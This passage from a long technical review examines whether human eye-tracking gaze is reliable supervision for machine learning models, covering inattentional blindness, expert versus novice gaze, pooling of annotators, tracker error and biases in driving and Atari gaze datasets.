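Some later experiments tested whether people gain anything by separating attention from gaze. MacInnes and colleagues had 19 students search for a symbol among 24, most of them hidden behind a grey mask. The students could see through a small window that followed either their gaze or a computer mouse. The mouse let them look at one place while uncovering another, but it slowed their search by 0.34 seconds. *Implicit processing during change blindness revealed with mouse-contingent and gaze-contingent displays* (Chetverikov, Kuvaldina and colleagues, 2018) had earlier found the opposite with a similar method. People looking for an object that kept changing took 8.0 seconds with the mouse and 10.4 seconds with the gaze-controlled window.

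Neither study settles the matter. Chetverikov and colleagues compared students in Russia with students in Iceland who used different equipment. MacInnes and colleagues tested the same people under both conditions, but the extra 0.34 seconds may partly reflect the effort of moving a mouse.

The link between attention and eye movements supports the attention premise less than it seems to, because it concerns only the moment before the eyes arrive. Attention can move elsewhere during the fixation that follows. In *Moving attention through visual space*, Shulman, Remington and McLean found that people could shift their attention within half a second of a cue while their eyes stayed still. A gaze map gives more weight to longer fixations, even though the link is weakest as evidence of attention late in a long fixation.

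Attention goes wherever the eyes are about to go, but it also goes to places the eyes never reach, so the reply doesn't address false negatives. It is also harder to apply when people look at the empty centre of a group. Their attention presumably moved to the centre before their eyes did, yet nothing there was useful to them.

### Could microsaccades reveal hidden attention?

Even when people try to keep their eyes still, their eyes make tiny jumps called microsaccades about once or twice a second. Several studies have found that these tend to point towards where a person is covertly attending. If the effect is reliable, an eye tracker could record some covert attention, and a gaze map could include the cyclist that the driver noticed but didn't look at.

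Barnhart, Costela and colleagues (2019), in *Microsaccades reflect the dynamics of misdirected attention in magic*, tried this with a magic trick. A coin slides from under one napkin to another in full view while the magician shows the audience the inside of a cup. In an earlier study, 55% of viewers missed the coin's movement, and where they were looking halfway through the movement was unrelated to whether they noticed it. In the new study, students watched videos of the trick many times, knowing that the coin might move. They also had to memorise coloured dots shown inside the cup. The directions of their microsaccades reflected where their covert attention was.

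Researchers have disputed how to interpret such results. Horowitz and colleagues looked at trials in which a microsaccade pointed away from the cue and towards the place where the target then appeared. If microsaccades follow attention, people should have responded faster on these trials, but they did not. Other researchers replied with new analyses and a better-controlled experiment that found a stronger link. According to Barnhart and colleagues, most researchers now accept that some relationship exists. But a weak relationship found by averaging over many trials is of little use to a developer who needs to know what a driver noticed on one occasion.

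The equipment is another obstacle. Barnhart and colleagues recorded both eyes 500 times a second, with each student's head on a chin rest, and recalibrated the tracker after every twelve trials. A constant offset would matter less here than for ordinary gaze maps, because it doesn't change the direction of a jump. Noise is a bigger problem, because it easily hides jumps of less than a degree when the head is free to move.

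Microsaccades are also rare when they would be most useful. In the magic study, viewers made 0.71 per second just before they had to watch both the cup and the coin, and 0.38 per second just after. The second rate is about one every 2.6 seconds, and a driver may have to brake sooner than that. A microsaccade gives a direction at best, so even a reliable one pointing left would not distinguish the cyclist from the parked car behind them. Barnhart and colleagues are hopeful about applied uses, but at present microsaccades can't fill in the false negatives on a gaze map made outside the laboratory.

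### Looking straight at something and missing it

*Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review, found five studies of it in radiology. The best known is a 2013 experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe, in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of lung scans for nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty radiologists did not report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it.

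The gorilla was irrelevant to the nodule search, so the radiologists could miss it and still do the job well. Other studies in the review used findings a doctor would want to know about, such as a large breast mass. People also often miss what they are looking at in simpler displays. Chetverikov and colleagues cite experiments in which people fixated a changing object without noticing the change on around 40% of trials. Researchers have called these lapses "attentive blank stares".

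Phone calls have a similar effect on drivers. In *Cell Phone-Induced Failures of Visual Attention During Simulated Driving* (Strayer, Drews and Johnston, 2003), 20 students drove through a simulated town, talking on a hands-free phone for half the time. They passed 15 billboards in each half and afterwards took a surprise memory test.

| | Driving only | Driving and talking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of billboards fixated | 66% | 62% |
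| Average time on a billboard | 1.12 seconds | 1.01 seconds |
| Share of fixated billboards recognised later | 50% | 24% |

The small differences in looking were not statistically significant, but recognition fell by half. A gaze map from the phone calls would look almost the same as one from undistracted driving. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded episodes in which the driver was distracted, but that only works if somebody knows the driver was distracted. In this experiment, the time spent looking at the billboards would not have revealed it.

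The drivers may instead have seen the billboards and then forgotten them. Strayer and colleagues tested this by showing 30 people words for half a second each, at the point they were following with a joystick, both with and without a phone call. Afterwards, these words and new ones emerged slowly from behind a cloud of dots, and people named each one aloud as soon as they could. This test can reveal traces of earlier perception even when people don't consciously remember a word. People named words from the phone-free period 138 milliseconds faster than new words, but words from the phone call only 76 milliseconds faster. The difference is small, but it suggests that people on the phone took in less to begin with. In another of the experiments, drivers in heavy traffic also braked more slowly for the car in front when on the phone, taking 1.11 seconds rather than 0.93.

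A gaze map can be correct even when the driver looks without noticing. Gaze on a billboard is a false positive whether or not the driver read it, because the billboard is irrelevant to driving. But a red light is relevant, so if a distracted driver stares at it and drives on, the map is still correct even though the driver's action is wrong. Training on that moment would direct the model's attention to the light while teaching it to keep going, so gaze supervision could make things worse by helping the model learn the mistake.

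### Missed nodules and wandering minds

In radiology, researchers can estimate how often people miss things they have looked at, because later evidence can show where a nodule was. In 1978 Kundel, Nodine and Carmody sorted the nodules that radiologists had missed on chest X-rays by how long their gaze had stayed nearby. They called a miss a scanning error if the gaze never came close, a recognition error if it came close but only briefly, and a decision error if it stayed for a long time, on the theory that the radiologist had then noticed something and judged it harmless. About 30% of the misses were scanning errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors.

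By this count, radiologists had looked at roughly 70% of the nodules they missed. In those cases, a system trained on their gaze and their reports would receive a gaze map marking the nodule, paired with a report of a clear lung. The map would leave out the nodule only in the scanning errors. In this kind of work, gaze can be more accurate than the judgement it accompanies, and a developer might do better to have a scan checked again when a radiologist looked for a long time at a spot judged healthy.

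The split between recognition and decision errors is less certain than the percentages make it look, because it depends on how long a look researchers require before they classify a miss as a decision error. A radiologist who looked at a spot for a long time may have been weighing up a suspicious shadow or thinking about something else. The total share of misses in which the radiologist looked near the abnormality doesn't depend on that time threshold, but it does depend on how close a look has to be to count.

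Minds also wander during reading. In a 2010 study, Reichle, Reineberg and Schooler had four people read Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility* on a screen and report when they caught themselves not taking it in. The researchers also interrupted them occasionally to ask whether their minds were wandering. During mindless reading, the eyes kept moving along the lines, but fixations were longer and depended less on how long or how common each word was.

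A gaze map made from these data would mark the words the reader had failed to take in, and mark them more strongly because the fixations were longer. Four readers are too few to say how large the effect is in general. But developers could use the finding to check annotators' attention without asking what they were thinking. If an annotator's fixations no longer vary with the difficulty of the words, the annotator may have stopped reading. Detecting this takes a long stretch of text, so the check could identify fifteen minutes of inattention more easily than a lapse during a single sentence.

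### When something grabs the eyes

In the cases so far, people chose where to look, but sudden events can also move the eyes involuntarily. In a 1998 experiment by Theeuwes and colleagues, people saw a ring of grey circles. All but one turned red, and the task was to look at the one that stayed grey. On some trials, an extra, irrelevant red circle appeared at the same moment. People's eyes often went towards it first and rested there for 25 to 150 milliseconds before moving to the grey circle.

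This is almost exactly the test that the invariance condition calls for. The researchers changed something irrelevant, kept everything relevant the same, and saw gaze change. Here the condition fails even for people who understand the task and are trying to do it.

Brief glances like these add little to a gaze map, and excluding fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds, as Strayer and colleagues did, would remove some of them. People also resisted the extra circle when they had time to attend to the right place before it appeared. That may be why so few objects drew people's eyes merely by being big or bright in Land and colleagues' study of tea-making. Little appears suddenly in a kitchen, and the tea-maker usually knows what they need next.

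Games and traffic are less orderly, and some of their distractions come at predictable times. For example, the brake lamp on the dashboard lights up suddenly at the edge of vision. If it draws the eye for even a tenth of a second, the gaze data will contain a false positive at every stop and almost none at other times.

### Which errors to expect from which task

Monitoring several things at once, such as players on a pitch or enemies in a game, mostly produces false negatives. It also produces false positives in the empty space between the targets, especially when the targets look alike. Steering consistently produces false negatives at the near edges of the road. In reading, gaze labels omit short words and place weight too far back along the line. These errors occur even when people perform the task well, so choosing better demonstrators won't remove them.

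People searching for something inconspicuous, as radiologists do, look at many places that turn out not to matter, and sometimes look at the right place but misjudge what they see. Conversation and long or repetitive work have a similar effect, because people's eyes keep moving more or less as usual after their attention has drifted. Sudden flashes and movements in a scene produce brief false positives, which do the most harm when the distraction coincides with the action the system is learning.

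## How expertise changes where people look

The competence premise holds that a demonstrator's choice of where to look is worth copying. Most of the evidence for it comes from eye-tracking studies of experts and novices doing the same task. If part of expertise is knowing where to look, experts should look more often than novices at the places that matter for the task.

### What two reviews found

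*Expertise Differences in the Comprehension of Visualizations* (Gegenfurtner, Lehtinen and Säljö, 2011) combined 73 datasets from sport, medicine, transport and other fields, covering 819 experts, 187 intermediates and 893 novices. It expressed each difference between experts and novices as a correlation from −1 to +1. A positive number means experts scored higher on that measure, and zero means no difference.

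| Measure | Correlation with expertise | Sets of data |
|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations on relevant areas | +0.53 | 8 |
| Number of fixations on redundant areas | −0.31 | 3 |
| Length of fixations on relevant areas | +0.27 | 15 |
| Length of fixations on redundant areas | −0.43 | 8 |
| Time before first looking at a relevant area | −0.31 | 7 |
| Total number of fixations | −0.04 | 43 |

Experts looked around about as much as novices, but they aimed more of their fixations at relevant areas and reached those areas sooner. The correlation of 0.53 is large, with expertise accounting for about 28% of the variation between people, but it comes from only 8 datasets with 185 people in total. The length of fixations on relevant areas also varied so much between studies that experts probably looked for less time than novices in some of them.

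Brams, Ziv and colleagues (2019), in *The Relationship Between Gaze Behavior, Expertise, and Performance*, reviewed 73 studies, about half of them on sport. Experts looked more often or for longer at relevant areas in 25 of the 31 sports studies that measured this. In medicine, six studies found the same pattern, six found the opposite or mixed results, and one found no difference.

The reviews therefore disagree about medicine. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' averages suggest experts in general select relevant areas better. Brams and colleagues accept this for most fields, but think medical expertise depends more on taking in a wide area at once. The reviews also disagree about saccades. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that experts made longer ones, and took this as a sign that experts use more of their peripheral vision. In Brams and colleagues' six medical studies, experts' saccades were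 shorter in three and longer in only one.

Some of the disagreement may arise because studies define "expert" differently. Brams and colleagues mention one study of medical images that counted people with two years' experience as experts, and another that counted people with three or four years' experience as novices. A developer who buys "expert gaze data" could be getting data collected under either definition.

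### Chess players who look between the pieces

Chess experts sometimes don't need to look at the pieces. In *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001) showed 40 people a three-by-three board with a black king in one of the top corners and one or two pieces that might be attacking it. People began each trial looking at the centre square, which was always empty, and pressed a button to indicate whether the king was in check.

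Experts kept their eyes on the empty square throughout 15.9% of trials, compared with 1.6% for novices. They were also faster (0.86 seconds against 1.21) and made fewer errors (1.3% against 3.7%). When experts did move their eyes, a smaller share of their fixations landed on pieces than among novices.

The board was 9 degrees wide, so the king stood about 4.2 degrees from the centre. If an expert never looks away from the centre, a gaze map blurred with a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 degrees gives the empty square there a weight of 1 and the king about 0.11. The novice is slower and less accurate, but the novice's gaze map is more likely to mark the king and its attacker.

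A second experiment tested whether this ability comes from knowing chess. Another 32 people looked for a piece that kept changing on a full-sized board, while a computer hid every piece outside a circle around their point of gaze. The computer adjusted the circle to find the smallest size that didn't slow them down. With positions from real games, experts needed a much larger circle than anyone else, which means they were using information from a wider area. When the researchers shuffled the pieces, the experts' advantage disappeared.

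Expert gaze is more informative when players have to choose a move. Brams and colleagues describe a 2014 study by Sheridan and Reingold in which players looked for White's best move. Experts directed more of their first five fixations to relevant parts of the board than novices did. A full board offers many places to look, so choosing among them takes skill. The miniature board offered almost no choice of where to look, and expertise mainly made looking around unnecessary.

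### Radiologists who find the abnormality sooner

Experts typically look at an abnormality within 0.5 to 2 seconds on a mammogram or CT scan, and within about 3 seconds on a chest or bone X-ray, according to the review *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*. Novices and laypeople spend roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as long on an image overall as experts do.

Experts also examine only a small part of the image with central vision, 15–20% on average according to *The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception*. It is less certain that they cover less of the image than novices do, because *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* reports that differences in coverage are inconsistent across studies.

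Experts may skip so much because they can rule out healthy tissue with peripheral vision, or because they know where abnormalities usually occur. *The Holistic Processing Account* allows for both explanations. If a radiologist checked an area with peripheral vision, that area contributed to the diagnosis, so leaving it off the gaze map is a false negative. The map is right to omit an area the radiologist ignored because disease is rare there, but a system trained to ignore it too may miss disease when it does occur there.

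Medical expertise helps most clearly by removing false positives. In a 1996 study of mammograms that Brams and colleagues describe, meaningless bright spots attracted less experienced readers, while experts disregarded them. *Eye Movements as an Index of Pathologist Visual Expertise*, a pilot study, found that novices looked more often than experts at a distracting region of the tissue, but not at the region that mattered for the diagnosis. Expert gaze maps from that study would have been cleaner than novice maps, but would not have marked the important region more often.

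Where experts look also depends on what is in the image. In *The Effect of Expertise on Eye Movement Behaviour in Medical Image Perception* (Bertram, Helle and colleagues, 2013), radiologists, radiographers and psychology students watched nine sets of abdominal CT images. The radiologists made more fixations on the relevant areas when the images contained enlarged lymph nodes. Expert gaze may therefore be a better guide to why a radiologist reported a problem than to why they reported none.

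### Athletes and drivers who watch from one place

Athletes often have to follow several opponents or limbs at once. *Perception and Action in Sports* (2020) draws on a review of 29 studies to distinguish three uses of a steady gaze. With a foveal spot, the athlete looks directly at what matters, such as the rim of the basket before a free throw. A gaze anchor is a position, sometimes in empty space, from which the athlete monitors several things with peripheral vision. A visual pivot is a central position from which the eyes can jump quickly to any of several places.

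Martial artists anchor their gaze according to the attacks they expect. Hausegger and colleagues found in 2019 that experts in Qwan Ki Do, who face attacks from both arms and legs, look higher up the opponent's body than experts in taekwondo, who mostly face kicks. In both groups, the gaze map marks a point on the body while the fighter watches for movement elsewhere.

The three uses can look identical in a recording. *Perception and Action in Sports* gives the example of a basketball player with the ball who looks at the rim. The player may be aiming or may be keeping track of a teammate who is running into position, and gaze data alone can't show which.

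This also casts some doubt on the strong results for sport. Brams and colleagues include a study in which karate experts looked at fewer places than novices and spent more time on the opponent's head and torso. If researchers count the torso as relevant, the experts appear to be good at choosing where to look, even if they were using it as an anchor while watching the arms and legs out of the corner of their eye. The researchers may be right to count it, because the torso may also reveal an attack. But if they decide what is relevant by asking experts or watching where experts look, they have partly assumed the result.

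The evidence on drivers is thinner. Brams and colleagues found two hazard-detection studies, one of car drivers and one of motorcyclists, in which experienced people made shorter saccades than inexperienced ones. They suggest that it helps to keep looking near the point on the horizon where the vehicle is heading, because peripheral vision can then pick up movement on either side. They decline to generalise, because experienced drivers adapt to the traffic. Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022), in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*, reviewed 60 papers and also found that people use peripheral vision to monitor things like road edges and traffic signs. If experienced drivers do this more, their gaze maps will mark the road ahead and leave out much of what they are monitoring.

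### A better selection but a poorer record

An expert's gaze map can include fewer irrelevant regions than a novice's but miss more of the relevant ones.

The best evidence that experts rely more on peripheral vision comes from a 1996 study of pilots by Fox and colleagues, which Brams and colleagues cite. Blocking the area around the point of gaze reduced the performance of highly experienced pilots more than that of less experienced ones, so the experienced pilots must have been getting useful information from places they weren't looking at.

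Experts may also skip things they already know. In a 2014 study by van Meeuwen and colleagues, air traffic controllers and trainees decided the best order for aircraft to land. Novices looked longer than experts at the point that every aircraft must pass through before its final approach, perhaps because the experts didn't need to check where it was. That point still matters to the task, so a system that learned from the experts' gaze might give it too little weight.

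Some experts, however, have more complete gaze maps than novices. *Eye-tracking research on teacher professional vision*, a meta-analysis, found that experienced teachers looked more at their students and spread their gaze more evenly among them. Inexperienced teachers looked more at teaching materials and other objects. One possible explanation is that students are too far apart for a teacher to read thirty faces from one point of gaze, whereas a chess expert can take in nine squares at a glance. If so, expert gaze should be most useful when the important things are far apart and must be seen in fine detail.

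Attempts to teach people using expert gaze have had mixed results. *Perception and Action in Sports* reports that showing beach volleyball players where to look did not improve their anticipation more than other kinds of training. But Brams and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which radiologists made fewer errors after training in systematic scanning. A person who copies an expert's gaze doesn't acquire the knowledge the expert uses to interpret what they see, either directly or in peripheral vision.

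A direct test of whether experts' gaze is better training data than novices' would be to train the same model twice on the same images and correct answers, once with each group's gaze. None of the studies above did this. *Extracting decision-making features from the unstructured eye movements of clinicians* describes AI models that classify clinicians' expertise from how they look at glaucoma scans. Even a perfect classifier would show only that the two groups' gaze differs, not which group's gaze makes better training data.

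### Differences between people of equal skill

People also have their own ways of looking. Greene, Liu and Wolfe's classifier recognised individual viewers more often than chance, though its summary features may have captured the rhythm of each person's eye movements more than where they looked.

Two experts may also have learned different strategies, as the two groups of martial artists had. *Viewing angle, skill level and task representativeness affect response times*, a study of basketball defence, notes that athletes differ in visual skills and strategies, and that disrupting these might impair their performance. Developers therefore can't simply tell every demonstrator to look in the same places.

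With only one demonstrator, it is hard to tell which glances the task requires and which are habits. If a player glances at the score after every point, the gaze map marks the score as consistently as the ball. Recording a second player who never checks the score would show that the first player's glances at it are a habit.

### Pooling several people's gaze

Suppose five people look at a scene independently, each with a 60% chance of looking at a place that matters for the task and a 10% chance of looking at a particular distraction. The resulting supervision depends on how developers combine the recordings.

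| Rule for marking a place | Needed place marked | Distraction marked |
|---|---|---|
| One person looked at it | 60% | 10% |
| At least one of five looked at it | 99% | 41% |
| At least three of five looked at it | 68% | 1% |

Marking every place that any of the five people looked at nearly eliminates false negatives but quadruples false positives. Marking only the places that most of them looked at leaves almost no false positives, and it still marks the needed place slightly more often than one person's gaze would. Averaging the five maps keeps the expected weights at 0.6 for the needed place and 0.1 for an unneeded one, with less random variation.

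All of this assumes that people's errors are independent, but many are not. If each person has only a 5% chance of looking at the near edge of the road, a majority of five will look at it in about one case in 900, so pooling would make a shared false negative worse. Similarly, if a flashing lamp attracts 80% of people, a majority of five will look at it 94% of the time.

Averaging gaze coordinates instead of maps creates another error. If one defender watches the opponent on the left and another watches the one on the right, their average gaze point lies in the empty space between the two opponents.

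Pooling also requires several people to see the same image. Many radiologists can read the same scan, but two people playing the same game soon see different screens. Developers could show a recording of one player's game to others, although viewers who aren't playing may look at different things than the player did. Developers could also use synthetic gaze, which is predicted by a model trained on other people's eye movements, but the model is likely to repeat the errors those people share.

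### Gaze on correct and incorrect trials

Developers might do better to select gaze data from successful attempts than from experts. Only 12 of the 73 studies in Brams and colleagues' review directly related gaze to performance. In one of them, eight international badminton players and eight novices tried to return serves shown on video. Both groups looked at the racket more on trials they got right than on those they got wrong. Radiologists who looked at a fracture sooner were more often correct, and pilots who attended more to the signs of a fault made more accurate decisions.

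These are correlations, and an easy case could produce both an early look and a right answer. There are also exceptions. In a 1996 mammography study by Krupinski, longer gaze was associated with missed lesions, which fits the earlier finding that radiologists often look at nodules they fail to report. Among gymnastics judges, novices and intermediates looked longer at the mistakes they reported than at the ones they didn't, but international judges, the most expert group, looked at both for about the same time.

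Keeping only correct trials works best when each trial contains one decision, such as a single badminton return. A drive without a collision contains many decisions, and the driver may have looked in the wrong place for several of them. Filtering also removes little when the task is easy. In Reingold and colleagues' check-detection task, even novices were right 96% of the time, so a filter would have kept nearly all their trials, along with those in which experts answered correctly without looking at a single piece.

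## How recording conditions distort gaze data

Choosing good demonstrators and successful attempts does not help if their gaze is recorded in the wrong place. Eye trackers measure where people look only approximately, and the set-up for collecting the data can also change where they look.

### Accuracy, precision and data loss

Niehorster and colleagues define accuracy as how close the recorded gaze position is to the true one. Precision is how close repeated measurements are to one another while the eye stays still. Data loss is the share of expected measurements that the tracker fails to deliver.

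To check accuracy, researchers show a small target, assume that the person is looking at it, and measure the angle between the target and the average recorded gaze. They often do this straight after calibration, in which the person looks at several known points so that the software can match images of the eye to places on the screen. One common measure of imprecision is the spread of the samples during a steady look:

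STD = √[(1/n) Σ ((xᵢ − x̄)² + (yᵢ − ȳ)²)]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of each of the n samples, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. A tracker can have a tiny spread and still record the same wrong place every time. This constant offset is a worse fault for a gaze map than scatter because it moves the whole marked area off the pedestrian and onto something else, and averaging can't correct it. Scatter widens the area around the pedestrian, but averaging many samples removes most of it.

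Blinks can remove up to about 10% of a recording. Data loss matters most when it is uneven. In *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024) estimated how many video frames were missing from LBW, a dataset recorded on real roads. The share was 16–19% while drivers sped up or slowed down, but 32–35% during turns and lane changes, when drivers have the most reason to look around.

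### Errors that grow during a session

Even after a good calibration, the recorded gaze position drifts when the head moves, when eye-tracking glasses slip, or when the pupil changes size, which many trackers record as an eye movement. The pupil error could be especially problematic for gaze supervision. Pupils shrink in bright light, so a flash on the screen might shift the recorded gaze point even though the eye has not moved. Longer recordings would not average this out, because the error would return with every flash.

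The calibration of eye-tracking glasses is also correct only at about the distance where it took place, because the scene camera and the wearer's eye are in slightly different positions. *How robust are wearable eye trackers* describes a model of glasses that calibrates at about 1 metre, but the targets in that study were 1.9 metres away.

The players and drivers in the GABRIL study used a low-cost Gazepoint tracker. *Validation of Gazepoint low-cost eye-tracking and psychophysiology bundle* found an average error of 0.77 degrees, but the error on individual trials ranged from 0.23 to 13.53 degrees. At a viewing distance of 65 cm, the largest error would put the gaze point almost 16 cm from its true position. The tracker lost 8.3% of the gaze data on average. Losses grew during the session and fell after recalibration.

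Testing an eye tracker again after a trial shows how much the recording has drifted. For *Atari-HEAD*, a dataset of people playing Atari games, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020) calibrated a laboratory tracker on 16 points before each trial and tested it on the same points afterwards. The average error at the end was 0.40 degrees over 471 trials. Data loss seems to have been a bigger problem. At 1,000 samples per second, 117 hours of play should give about 421 million samples, but the dataset has 329 million usable ones. If the tracker ran throughout, about 22% were lost or unusable.

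### One degree in a small game frame

In the GABRIL set-up, these errors can be compared with the size of a small object, the ball in Breakout. One degree at the viewing distance of 65 cm is 1.13 cm on the screen. If the game fills a 23.8-inch widescreen monitor, about 52.7 cm wide and 29.6 cm high, each pixel of the 84-by-84 frame that the network receives covers about 0.63 cm across and 0.35 cm down. The ball is about 2 pixels wide and 4 pixels high in the original 160-by-210 picture, so it shrinks to about 1 by 1.6 pixels in the network's frame.

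| | On the monitor | Small-frame pixels, if sideways | Small-frame pixels, if up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of 0.5° (typical laboratory tracker) | 0.57 cm | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Error of 0.77° (Gazepoint test) | 0.87 cm | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Error of 1° | 1.13 cm | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Size of the Breakout ball | 0.66 by 0.56 cm | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Even a half-degree error can therefore move the gaze point off the ball. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compensate with heavy blurring. Their Gaussian has a width of 15, apparently in pixels of the small frame, so the ball still gets about 99% of the maximum weight if the recorded gaze is 0.77 degrees too low. If the width were 1 pixel, narrow enough to isolate the ball, the ball would get about 5%.

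But the wide Gaussian also gives at least half the maximum weight to everything within about 18 pixels of its center, an area covering about 14% of the frame. The ball covers roughly 0.02%, so the map can indicate a region of the screen but cannot pick out the ball. That may be enough in Breakout, where the ball is often alone in open space. In a crowded game, the same region could hold several enemies, and the map would mark them all.

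### Settings that studies leave out

Readers can judge these errors only if researchers report them. In 2022, Kenneth Holmqvist and a large group of colleagues published an article that set out the basis for a reporting guideline. Holmqvist, Örbom and colleagues (2024) withdrew it in *Retraction Note* because some of its statements relied on two earlier works that they should not have used. The current alternative is a checklist by Dunn, Alexander and colleagues (2023) in *Minimal reporting guideline for research involving eye tracking (2023 edition)*. They wrote it before the retraction and call the withdrawn article its foundation, but they chose the items through their own discussions and votes.

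Under the checklist, every eye-tracking study should report 12 items, including the calibration method, the measurement error, the data loss and each processing step. The GABRIL paper names its tracker and gives the monitor size and viewing distance, but doesn't report calibration error or data loss. A reader can't tell whether its gaze points were typically off by half a degree or two degrees.

The settings for detecting fixations also affect gaze data. Suppose a player looks at an enemy for 300 milliseconds and the tracker loses 20 milliseconds in the middle. One algorithm bridges the gap and records a single fixation, while another records two fixations of 140 milliseconds each. If the developers discard everything under 150 milliseconds, the second algorithm's gaze map will omit the enemy. Niehorster and colleagues warn that noise and gaps can make fixation lengths appear to differ between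 groups who looked in the same way.

Researchers often don't report these settings. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of 23 studies of how people view AI-generated material, found that only nine clearly named their detection algorithm and only seven gave all its thresholds. Methods that build maps straight from raw gaze points, as GABRIL does, don't need these settings, but they keep any stray samples.

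### The pull of the screen centre

People viewing a picture on a screen tend to look at its middle, largely regardless of what it shows. Tatler described this centre bias in 2007. It depends partly on timing. According to *The temporal evolution of the central fixation bias in scene viewing* (2016), people's eyes initially move towards the centre, and the bias shrinks if researchers delay that first movement. Short video clips give viewers a new scene every few seconds, so they may produce more centre bias than a long game.

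Centre bias makes gaze easy to predict. *Quantifying the relative influence of photographer bias and viewing strategy* (Borji, Sihite and Itti, 2011) compared 30 models that predict where people look, and a plain blob in the middle of the image beat many of them. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found a similar effect in drivers' gaze. A baseline that predicted the same average gaze map for every video frame had a correlation of 0.46 with the human maps, compared with 0.59 for the best model. Without a safeguard in training, the paper's network also tended to predict a central blob.

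Centre bias matters for synthetic gaze because a predictor can score well by favouring the centre of the frame while missing the pedestrian at the kerb. Looking at the centre can still be correct, since in a road video it usually shows the road ahead, which drivers need to see. Developers could measure what moment-by-moment gaze adds by training a second policy with the same average gaze map for every frame. If that policy improves as much as the first, the benefit didn't come from knowing where the person looked at each moment.

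### Watching a drive instead of driving

Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary driving, so recording enough of them on the road would take a very long time. To build the BDD-A dataset, Xia and colleagues instead chose 1,232 clips of about ten seconds from dashboard cameras, each containing a braking event, and showed them to 45 people with driving experience. The viewers imagined they were driving instructors and pressed a key whenever they would have warned or corrected a student. At least four people watched each clip, and the researchers combined their gaze into one map per frame.

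They argue that a pooled map marks more of the important things than a single driver's gaze, and fewer trees and buildings. To test this, they collected laboratory gaze for clips from DR(eye)VE, an on-road dataset from *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (Palazzi, Abati and colleagues, 2017) in which drivers wore eye-tracking glasses. Then 32 other people compared the laboratory and on-road maps and chose the one closer to where a good driver would look. They chose the laboratory map in 71% of 736 trials.

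The judges' preference for the laboratory maps does not show that watching produces better gaze than driving. The laboratory maps combined gaze from several people and the on-road maps came from one driver, so pooling alone might explain the preference. The judges were also watching videos, so they could recognise only the dangers that the camera showed. They judged how the maps looked, and nobody in this comparison trained a driving policy on either map.

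Kotseruba and Tsotsos compared the gaze of drivers in the DR(eye)VE videos with that of people who watched the videos in a laboratory, using a dataset called MAAD. When the driver had right of way, the two groups' gaze patterns appeared similar. When the driver had to give way, drivers also looked far to the left and right, towards mirrors and side windows, while viewers kept their gaze nearer the centre. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the joining road, whereas viewers looked mostly at the middle of the picture or at passing vehicles.

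The viewers could not look beyond the edge of the video frame. They also had no control over the car, and they suffered no consequences if they overlooked a side road. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) points out that recorded footage can hardly simulate how other road users would respond to the driver's actions. A gaze map from the laboratory can therefore leave out a side road when the car has to give way there.

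Xia and colleagues offer reasonable evidence for using laboratory gaze. After extra training on gaze recorded in the laboratory for 200 DR(eye)VE clips, their model predicted the real drivers' gaze about as well as a model trained on real drivers. But in about 61% of DR(eye)VE frames the car is keeping its speed and lane, when drivers and viewers both look ahead, so agreement on this data is weak evidence about junctions.

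On-road gaze has its own errors, because software must transfer it from the driver's glasses to the view of a camera on the car. In most DR(eye)VE videos, the median transfer error was within 20 pixels in an image 1,920 pixels wide. But more than 13% of frames had much larger errors, half of them over 200 pixels. The errors grew at night and towards the sides of the picture. Blinks and saccades, which the dataset leaves in, make up another 27% of the data. At a junction, the on-road map may therefore mark the wrong object in the right direction, while the laboratory map may mark nothing in that direction. Some of Xia and colleagues' judges may have rejected on-road maps because of transfer errors rather than where the driver looked.

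A driving simulator avoids part of this problem. The drivers in the GABRIL study controlled the car themselves, and a tracker under the monitor recorded their gaze directly on the screen. But the recorded images cover only 60 degrees horizontally, and the drivers were told to look only at the monitor, so the data can't include glances through a side window either.

### Games that wait for the player

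Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second. For Atari-HEAD, Zhang and colleagues deliberately made the game stop at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held a key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second.

Reaction time is one source of distortion. People take about 250 to 300 milliseconds to respond, so when a game runs at full speed, the recording pairs each action with a frame that appeared after the one the player was responding to. In a Breakout example, the player moved the paddle left 287 milliseconds late and missed the ball. The recording paired that move with a frame 17 frames after the one that prompted it.

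The slower pace also gave players time to look. At full speed in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, one player was looking at a red car 205 milliseconds before a pink car hit their character. Finally, the pauses show which moments are difficult. In Frostbite, a player needed one fixation and 217 milliseconds for a simple decision, but several fixations and 1,158 milliseconds for a complicated one.

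A recording in which the player can stop the game should contain fewer false negatives, because the player has less need to watch several enemies at once by looking at the space between them. It may also contain more false positives, because a player with unlimited time can examine things that will matter only several moves later, which are irrelevant to a policy that predicts just the next key press. Stopping the game also changes how gaze relates to time, since the player can look at a single frame for more than a second.

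The four players averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with about 32 in an earlier study of people playing at full speed, though the two studies used different people and differed in more than pace. Banayeeanzade and colleagues got low scores when they trained ordinary behavioural cloning on Atari-HEAD, and suggested that the players may not have been good enough. That seems unlikely, because the players matched or beat world records in eight of the 20 games. The stop-and-start pace could also explain the low scores, but testing this would require recordings of the same players at both speeds.

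### Where people look when they demonstrate to a robot

The tea-makers in Land and colleagues' study rarely looked at their own hands. But people who demonstrate a task to a robot often work through a machine, which changes where they look. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) had 16 people pick up a fork or spoon and place it in a cup or on a knife rest. The researchers compared six ways of doing this, which they call devices.

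| Device | How the person did the task | Group |
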